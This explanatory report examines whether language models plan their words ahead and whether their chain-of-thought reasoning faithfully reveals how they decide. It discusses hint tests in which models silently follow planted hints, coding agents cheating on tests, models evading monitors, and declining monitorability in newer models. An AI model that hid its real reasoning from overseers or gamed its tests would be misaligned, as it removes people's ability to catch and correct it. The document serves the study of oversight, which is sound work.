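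Related verbs interfered with sentences that started with an object, but not with those that started with a subject. Momma and colleagues attribute this to verbs being more closely tied to objects than to subjects. An object can change what a verb means, as in running a race and running a company, but a subject rarely does. The average starting times in the sentence experiment were ambiguous, and the researchers also relied on how widely the times were spread. According to Wheeldon and Konopka, later work in English also found early verb selection for some sentences and mixed results for others. Speakers seem to plan a later word early when the grammar of an earlier word depends on it.

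### Sums with and without a deadline

In the experiments so far, speakers could see the content of the sentence. In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) instead had participants work out the content by adding pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 21 + 22. Some had to reply in the form "The answer is forty-three". The first three words are the same for every problem, so a speaker could say them immediately and do the addition while speaking.

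Without time pressure, the participants all seemed to finish the calculation before they started speaking. On problems that involved no carrying, they waited about 2.3 seconds to speak, whether they said only the sum, put it at the start of a sentence or put it at the end. They waited longer when either the tens or the ones were harder to add, but they did not consistently take longer to say the words "the answer is" when the problem was harder.

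In a second experiment, a bar on the screen shrank until it disappeared, after two to four seconds, and the computer beeped at anyone who had not started speaking. The problem now stayed on the screen during the reply. These changes had a large effect on the same problems:

| Replies of the form "The answer is 43" | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before speaking | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
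| Time taken to say "the answer is" | about 460 ms | 750 ms |
| Correct sums | 94% | 96% |

People now stretched out the opening words, and did so more when the sum was hard, so they were calculating as they spoke. They still did some of the calculation before speaking, because they started 26 milliseconds later when the ones were hard to add, even though the ones come last in the sentence. Planning and speaking together took about a second less than before, with no loss of accuracy. Ferreira and Swets concluded that speakers can calculate and talk at the same time but choose how much they do so, and that they prefer to prepare more when free to choose.

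### What changes the scope

Several things besides time pressure affect how far ahead speakers plan, including memory load. *Cognitive constraints on advance planning of sentence intonation* (Ots, 2021) reviews experiments in which people described pictures while holding words or digits in memory. The extra load tended to reduce how far ahead they planned sounds, but mostly did not affect their planning of grammar. Few studies have tested these effects, and Ots found none on how load affects planning of the message itself.

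The difficulty of the sentence itself also affects how much speakers plan. Wheeldon and Konopka describe work by Konopka and Meyer (2014) in which people took in both characters early when an event was easy to grasp and describe, but quickly fixed on the character they would name first when it was hard. Dutch speakers took in more of an event before turning to the first word when they described it in English, their second language, than when they described it in Dutch. They could start with less prepared in Dutch, probably because they could count on finding the remaining words in time.

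Languages also encourage different planning habits. French usually puts a description after its noun, while English and German can put it before. *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* (Swets, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) found that speakers of English and German planned further ahead than speakers of French. The order of number words has a similar effect. French, like English, puts the tens first ("twenty-five"), while Dutch puts the units first ("five-and-twenty"). According to Ferreira and Swets, Brysbaert and colleagues (1998) found that French speakers solved 21 + 4 faster than 4 + 21, by 56 milliseconds, while Dutch speakers solved 4 + 21 faster, by 51 milliseconds. The difference disappeared when both groups typed their answers, since digits come in the same order in both languages.

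The role of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is less certain. In an earlier English study that Swets and colleagues summarise, people with better working memory looked further ahead before they spoke. They were also more likely to start with "the four-legged cat" when a three-legged cat would come up later in the sentence. But the 2021 study did not find this link again, as Wheeldon and Konopka note.

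People often know the gist of a sentence and part of its grammatical structure before they start speaking, and choose many of the words as they go. How much they prepare depends on the task, the language and the time available, so no single unit of planning fits all of this evidence.

### Whether people can report their reasons

None of these speakers had to justify anything. Preparing an explanation in advance does not make it false, just as preparing "The tailor is cutting the dress" does not make that description wrong. Suppose a woman turns down a job because the commute is too long, and a friend later asks her why. She may have the word "commute" ready before she starts her reply. Her explanation came too late to influence the decision, but it is accurate if she remembers her reason correctly. In the terms used for models, it is faithful without being load-bearing.

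Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people's explanations of their decisions are often misleading because the stated reasons played no part. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice using general ideas about why someone would make it, rather than by looking back at how they made it, so an outside observer with the same ideas would give much the same explanation.

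Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph and asked for the reasons. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness. They found no clear differences in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

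The experiment with swapped photographs shows that people can sincerely invent reasons for a conclusion that someone else supplied. It doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary life, because the participants may have remembered their real reasons when there was no swap. The choices were also trivial, and someone who picks a face or a pair of stockings in a few seconds may have few conscious reasons to remember. Still, a listener could not have reliably told from an explanation's tone or detail whether it was invented.

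K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a different kind of report in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can reliably say what is on their minds while they work on a task, as long as nobody asks them to explain it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head might say "17 times 20, 340… 17 times 4, 68… 408". They have to keep 340 in mind until they add 68, so they can report it without changing their method. But asking them to explain each step makes them look for reasons they would not otherwise have thought about, and can change how they do the task.

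On this view, the shoppers in the stocking study could not have known what they were asked to report. The researchers questioned them after they had chosen, about a cause they had probably paid no attention to. Only someone who compares many shoppers can see the effect of position. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they were attending to and what they intended. The two sides therefore disagree more about how often people's thoughts explain what they do than about whether people can report those thoughts.

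Think-aloud reports also have gaps. Ericsson and Simon expected them to leave out rapid or automatic steps. A chess master, for example, may see a good move at once and be able to name it, but not say how they recognised it. A report can therefore be accurate in everything it includes and still omit the step that determined the choice.

### From speakers to language models

People, like models, can plan their wording before they have reached a conclusion. When given a deadline, speakers in the addition experiment committed to "The answer is" while still working out the number. Left-to-right models can also hold latent plans for later words, but evidence of such a plan does not show that the model has determined its answer.

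The dispute over self-report suggests a way to sort written reasoning. Intermediate results that a model needs for its next step resemble the 340 in the multiplication. An explanation that a user requests after the answer is closer to the shoppers' reasons. A chain of thought looks like thinking aloud because it appears before the answer, but it may still justify an answer the model had already chosen. Like the chess master's account, it may also leave out what determined the choice.

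Choice blindness closely resembles what happened when Horvitz and colleagues put correct answers into LLaDA's canvas and let it write the working. Both the participants and the model produced plausible support for a conclusion the experimenter had supplied.

The flexibility of human planning is a reason to be wary of general claims about models. Speakers worked out the same sums before speaking in one experiment and while speaking in the other. Block size similarly affected when LLaDA's answer appeared. A measurement made with one task and one set of instructions or sampler settings may not hold for another.

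The comparison with human speakers does not hold for time and memory. Silent thought takes a person time, so psychologists can detect it as a delay. A standard left-to-right model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it cannot pause for two seconds to finish a calculation, and any equivalent of hesitation it has would not appear as a measurable delay.

People also have reasons to plan in small pieces that models may not share. Speakers must hold prepared words in a limited memory, and in conversation they often have only about 200 milliseconds between one person's turn and the next. A transformer can consult all the earlier text in its context at each step. So the fact that people choose their words a few at a time is not evidence that models do. Researchers also can't assume that a model has a separate message level, with content but no words, just because theories of speech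 include one.

Diffusion models resemble speakers even less, because they can produce the end of a text before the beginning, while a speaker who knows how a sentence will end must still say the words in order. A person who writes the last line of an essay before the argument is a closer comparison, but the planning experiments described here tested only people who were speaking.

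## Behavioural tests: how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning

A left-to-right model doesn't hesitate as speakers do, so researchers who can't access its activations have to experiment on its replies. They have three main ways to do this, and each leaves a different question unanswered.

| Test | Informative result | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint in the question | The answer follows the hint, but the reasoning doesn't mention it | When the model settled on the answer |
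| Cut or corrupt the reasoning | The answer stays the same | Whether the model ignored the text or repaired it |
| Forbid written reasoning | The model solves the problem anyway | Whether it relies on written steps when it can write them |

### Planting a hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical hint test. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and notes the model's answer, say B. The researcher then picks another option at random, say D, and asks the question again, first adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher scores only these cases. The reasoning passes if it mentions the professor and fails if it defends D on other grounds.

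Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved examples in which the right option was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations changed to support the wrong answers. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. It is, because the penalty area extends 18 yards from the goal, but the examples led a model to write that the phrase belonged to another sport. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that had followed a hint, and only one mentioned the hint.

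Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs that score well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of hint, including harmless ones, such as a user's opinion, and ones that should worry an overseer, such as a message that offered the answer and said it came from unauthorised access. Models also change their answers by chance, so the team used switches to options that no hint had suggested to estimate how often this happened, and corrected for it.

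Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases that counted and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the more worrying hints, the rates were 20% and 29%. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers at first made mentions more frequent, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The team then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six training set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

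These rates depend on the type of hint and on whether researchers check the reasoning or the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the study used only hints that push a model towards agreeing with someone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword search that found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed.

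Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments in favour of D. It finds one, writes it down and answers D because of it. The answer depends on the written argument, since the model might have gone back to B without it, but the reasoning is incomplete because it doesn't mention the professor's opinion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, and attributes many omissions to tight limits on the length of the reasoning. It adds that a model can mention a hint that didn't influence it.

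The point about incompleteness is sound, but a lack of space doesn't explain the results of Chen and colleagues. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint (about 2,060 tokens) than when it did (about 1,440).

Hint tests therefore give good evidence that written reasoning leaves out important causes of a model's answer, but little evidence about planning. This is because a model that picks D as soon as it reads the professor's name can fail the test in exactly the same way as one that moves towards D halfway through its working.

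### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers have to change the text before an answer to find out whether the answer depends on it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They let a model write its reasoning, cut the reasoning short after each sentence in turn, and made the model answer immediately from what was left.

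Suppose a chain of thought has five sentences. A researcher cuts it after zero, one, two, three and four sentences and has the model answer each time. These early answers match the original answer in 30%, 40%, 60%, 90% and 100% of runs. The average is 64%, so the early answers differ from the original 36% of the time. If the matches were 96%, 97%, 98%, 99% and 100%, they would differ only 2% of the time, and the sentences would hardly matter to the answer.

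Lanham and colleagues found a similar spread between subjects. When the model had to answer before finishing its reasoning, its answer differed from its final answer about 44% of the time on algebra word problems and 2% of the time on easy science questions. The same model can therefore rely on its reasoning for one task and barely use it for another. On most of the tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less than smaller ones did, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

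A chain of thought gives the model extra forward passes before it answers, which might help regardless of what the text says. To test this, the team replaced the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length and found no benefit. They also had a model reword the reasoning, in case the original phrasing carried hidden information, and the answers were about as accurate as before. These models therefore seemed to rely on the meaning of the text. However, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in December 2025 that filler text, or repeated copies of the problem, improved some newer models' answers to mathematics questions that they had to answer immediately.

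Corrupting a sentence gives results that are harder to interpret than cutting the text short. Suppose a researcher changes "3 × 2 = 6" to "3 × 2 = 7" in a model's written reasoning, and the model still answers 6. It may have computed 6 before it wrote anything, or it may have read the altered line and corrected the mistake. Both cases get the same score, even though the model used the written reasoning in the second. The researcher can tell them apart only if the model writes the correction down.

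A changed answer can also mislead, because reasoning that stops in the middle is unusual input for a model and may disturb an answer that normally wouldn't depend on the text. This may be one reason why Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's model ranked in the unexpected order when Jia and colleagues blocked access to the reasoning.

### Answering without written steps

Cutting the reasoning before its first sentence removes all of it. Researchers also use this as a separate test, to measure how hard a problem the model can solve without written reasoning. They must prevent the model from writing out its working elsewhere, because with its chain of thought switched off it can still do so in the visible reply or in a tool call, such as a short program. A task that requires an immediate number as the answer prevents both.

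A success shows what a model could settle before it writes anything, but not that it does so when it is free to write. Someone who can multiply 17 by 24 in their head may still work it out on paper and copy the result from there.

Failures without written steps are more useful to an overseer. If a model fails a kind of problem without written steps but solves it with them, the steps contributed something, and a monitor may be able to read what it was. The harder the problems a model can solve without written steps, the fewer tasks offer that assurance.

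### A test suite for monitors

The tests so far concern faithfulness. An overseer may care more about whether a monitor can detect what the model did. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broad set of tests for this at OpenAI, with GPT-5 Thinking as the main monitor. The suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention: the researchers change the input in a controlled way, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
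- Process: the model solves a problem with a known set of possible solution paths, and the monitor has to tell whether it took a particular one.
- Outcome-property: the monitor has to predict some property of the output, such as whether a coding agent cheated on its tests.

The score is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it leaves alone)

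The score multiplies the share of cheating runs a monitor flags by the share of honest runs it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of the honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Accuracy would be a poor substitute when cheating is rare, because if 1% of runs involved cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

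Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In the abstract, they describe frontier models as "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model uses more computing power, but its reasoning is easier to monitor.

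In both intervention tests and hint tests, random variation in a model's answers can look like an effect of the intervention or hint. If a model answers B in six runs out of ten and D in the other four, a switch from B to D after a hint may be chance, in which case no monitor could find its cause in the text. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which released most of the datasets in April 2026, added a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to questions dominated by this noise.

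The suite can't establish the order of a model's reasoning, such as whether it decided to cheat before writing anything. A model that did would still score well if its text revealed the cheating, like the coding agent that writes that it will remove a test. But the score does measure what an overseer loses when a model writes less.

### GPT-6 Astra and silent problem-solving

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a substantial drop in monitorability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in the company's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. With reasoning switched off, Astra also solved a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI does not plan to offer this mode to users, but the result matters for ordinary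 use because it shows how much Astra could work out before it starts to write.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured the change using mathematics problems, which it rates by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's December report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems without written working that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. The jump may be larger or smaller in other kinds of work.

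*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these figures, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at avoiding detection when told to, although OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

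A monitor can recognise many destructive actions without a chain of thought, because the actions themselves are incriminating. Losing the chain of thought matters most when the monitor needs to know what the model intended. If a model produces weak safety research, for example, its actions alone may not show whether it tried and failed or held back on purpose.

Lower monitorability can also distort other safety results. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI interprets this as a sign of better behaviour, and other tests based only on actions support that interpretation. But the monitor judged these runs by their chains of thought, and Astra's contain less incriminating information, so some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor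 missed.

### Recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, the repeated passes of a looped transformer, and linked this to hidden reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. After the first pass, the model feeds the activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again. Each token then gets 44 layers of computation, although the model stores only 22 sets of weights. The second pass takes as much computation as 22 additional layers would, so looping saves only memory.

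Looping a model's layers helps with the kind of work it would otherwise do in a chain of thought. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 in which reusing layers barely changed how much knowledge a model stored but improved its multi-step mathematics. In another model, which lets users choose the number of loops, scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while arithmetic and programming kept improving with more. A model with many loops could therefore carry out long calculations without writing them down, which is why looping raises opaque serial depth.

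OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra uses loops. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, replied to the report that the depth of the computation graph in its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before, presumably for a single token. His figure is compatible with a stack of layers that runs twice, with twice as many ordinary layers, or with neither, but it rules out a model that loops dozens of times through a stack as deep as GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but doubts that this contributes much to its performance or obscures its reasoning.

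If Pachocki's figure is right, extra depth probably doesn't explain most of the change. Opaque serial depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so it has at most about doubled since GPT-4 in 2023. AISI's measure of silent problem-solving rose more than sixfold across models much newer than GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because minutes of student time and layers of computation are different units and one extra pass might matter a great deal for some problems. But it suggests that Astra gets more done with a similar depth.

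Raschka also offers an innocent explanation for shorter reasoning. A capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret for that reason. He may be right about why the text gets shorter, but Guan and colleagues found that shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, whatever made it short.

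### Better prediction, less need to write

In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study of the causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two stand-ins for monitorability. One is how well a model performs without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, the model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. Performance without written steps improved as the base model's perplexity fell. The base model is the model as it comes out of pre-training, before developers train it to follow instructions or reason. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts real text:

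perplexity = exp( −(1/L) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 would lower the perplexity to 4.

The link plausibly exists because texts often state a result without the working. To predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to calculate it within one forward pass, so getting better at prediction partly means getting better at calculating without written steps.

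This trend is hard to stop because the purpose of pre-training is to lower perplexity. draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants all leading developers to publish both measures side by side. A correlation between models can't show that perplexity is the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. But it is consistent with Lanham and colleagues' 2023 finding that larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

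The study also qualifies OpenAI's earlier position on architecture. In September, Pachocki said chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. In November, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without written steps. Both can be true if better pre-training would have improved this kind of reasoning even without architectural changes, and newer architectures improve it further.

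OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect. The first shows only that a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, and such a model might still work through the problem in writing.

### Penalties that reach the reasoning

Reasoning can also become unfaithful for reasons unrelated to planning. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model can then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning.

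Someone who read only the written reasoning would see an improvement, even if the model took just as many shortcuts as before. The model might decide on each shortcut at the same point but no longer write about it. A hint test on such a model could show low faithfulness, and a researcher might wrongly attribute this to planning.

OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of some models during reinforcement learning, and its investigation concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely reassuring, enough to remove about 80% of the concern the reviewer would otherwise have had. OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading because it expects that enough of it would make reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra was under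 no significant pressure of this kind, so accidental grading probably doesn't explain the drop in Astra's monitorability.

Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The reward is based on mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning C reduces an observer's uncertainty about the output O:

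I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

H stands for uncertainty in bits. The team tried the reward on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it. Monitorability improved in all three. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the models don't learn to satisfy a particular one.

High mutual information does not show that the reasoning came first. In the example of whether 91 is prime, it was 0.39 bits for both the reasoning-first and the answer-first model. A model could earn this reward by fixing its answer first and then writing reasoning that clearly indicates it. Such reasoning would help a monitor predict what the model will do, but it wouldn't help a reader understand why. However, Bakker and Anwar report that the training made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. That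 result is more direct evidence on whether the answer depends on the text.

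## Reading activations: plans for words and structure in left-to-right models

Behavioural tests rarely show when a model chose what it wrote. Researchers with access to a model's activations can search them for a word the model has not yet written. Most of this work concerns minor choices, such as the rhyme at the end of a line or "a" versus "an", but researchers can check which later word an activation represents and what happens when they change that activation.

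### Why next-token training leads to preparation

A left-to-right model keeps the activations from every earlier position, and each new position can use them through a mechanism called attention. Information the model computes at the start of a line can therefore go unused for several tokens and then affect the end of the line.

Training encourages models to plan ahead because it adjusts everything that contributed to a bad prediction. If a model predicts the twentieth token badly, that includes activations at the fifth token. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term pre-caching for computing something that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones.

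In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) use an artificial task to show how pre-caching arises. The first half of each text consisted of random tokens. The second half repeated whichever tokens had most often followed "A" in the first half. To do well, a model must mark every token right after an "A", although the mark doesn't help it predict the next random token. Small transformers could learn the task under normal training, but they failed when the researchers stopped errors at later positions from adjusting earlier activations.

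Activations can also predict later text that the model hasn't prepared for. Wu and colleagues' "breadcrumbs" explanation is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful for later tokens. For example, a model that reads "Once upon a" has to represent that this is a fairy tale to predict "time". Fairy tales often mention princesses, so an observer could use the same activations to predict "princess" two sentences later better than chance, even though the model did nothing to prepare for that word. In models the size of GPT-2, they found mostly breadcrumbs, but pre-caching became noticeable in larger models.

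### The evidence for a latent plan

Because of breadcrumbs, finding information about a later word is not enough to establish a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a representation of a later word as a latent plan only if it meets two further conditions. It must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

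Their examples show why both conditions matter. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable, but it doesn't need a plan. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word in between.

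Researchers use a probe to find out whether information is present in a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as a later word, from the activations. To find out whether the information has any effect, researchers have to change the activations. Steering strengthens or weakens a direction in the activations associated with a word or sound. Patching swaps in activations from another text.

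### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a plan that meets these conditions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first trained a second network to reproduce part of Haiku's computation using 30 million units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word.

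Haiku was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also made the line end in "green" by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem. This worked at the line break but had no effect at any other token.

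The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features at the line break helped produce the word "like" by activating features that respond to comparisons. Without the "rabbit" features, the comparison disappeared from the line. The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which loses the rhyme but leads naturally to the new word.

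Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have chosen the other rhymes without planning them, or the second network may have missed the plans. The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but we can infer little from it about how often Haiku plans in other kinds of writing.

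### Articles and couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model had to choose an article that agreed with a noun it had not yet written. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it should write "an", because the noun is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The next two sometimes correctly wrote "an", and the largest did in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

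In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. When the model had correctly chosen "an", removing such features made "an" less likely. When it had got the article wrong, multiplying their strength by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default. Both changes also worked in the two middle models, so these seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

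Hanna and Ameisen tested simpler explanations. The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly. But the effect became much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so most of it passes through other features, including ones for the articles. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. That is less plausible for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the verb has to agree with the result of a subtraction. Models with at least 8 billion parameters chose "is" correctly. Smaller models could do the subtraction, but the result did not affect their choice of verb, and they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

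The models mostly failed a similar test in Spanish, where they had to choose between "el" and "la". They had few features for the planned nouns and often chose the wrong article. A model that plans in one language or task therefore may not plan in another, even when the tasks have the same form.

These plans reach only one word beyond the next. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the second line took the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The features clearly affected the last word, but there was little sign that the model chose the earlier words to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen took second lines written with and without the replacement, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish them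 while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often after both kinds of line.

The models seem to look up the rhyme late. Near the end of the second line, features that mark this point direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the models copy the sound from there.

Larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase. One model continued a children's story with "She saw a cat and started to follow it". When researchers strengthened its features for "night", it wrote "She saw a cat in the night", adding "in the" to lead up to "night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of such attempts produced a coherent sentence that contained the target word and had adapted to fit it.

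### Where models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it far better. The models therefore hold information about a coming rhyme that they don't hold about an arbitrary later word.

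This information became more concentrated at the line break as models grew. In Google's Gemma-3 family, probes at the line break outperformed probes at the next token by 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, probes at the line break had a clear advantage only in the largest models.

To test whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran a model on the "fright" line, patched in activations from the "fear" line at one position, and checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of lines that used the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

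| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30, five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, carry nearly all of this information from the last word to the line break. In the other large models, probes could find the rhyme at the line break, but changing it there had almost no effect on the next line. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, so the 67% is a rough figure, but the contrast is still clear because no other model they tested exceeded 7%.

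Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, obtained similar results but drew the opposite conclusion, that implicit planning is universal in models from 1 billion parameters up. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted the average activations for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with the other, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Adding it at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

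The disagreement is mostly about what changing the activations at a line's last word shows. If a model attends to "fright" when it produces the rhyme, as the Qwen-3 models seem to, then making the activations at "fright" resemble those for "fear" will change the rhyme even if the model planned nothing, because it alters the word the model is rhyming with. A line break has no sound, so if changing the activations there affects the rhyme, that is better evidence that the model planned ahead.

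Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme. For example, one model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model supply a new last word. All the models produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Hanna and Ameisen may have missed such an effect because they were still steering the model towards the rhyme when it chose the last word, which could have hidden a weak influence from the rest of the line.

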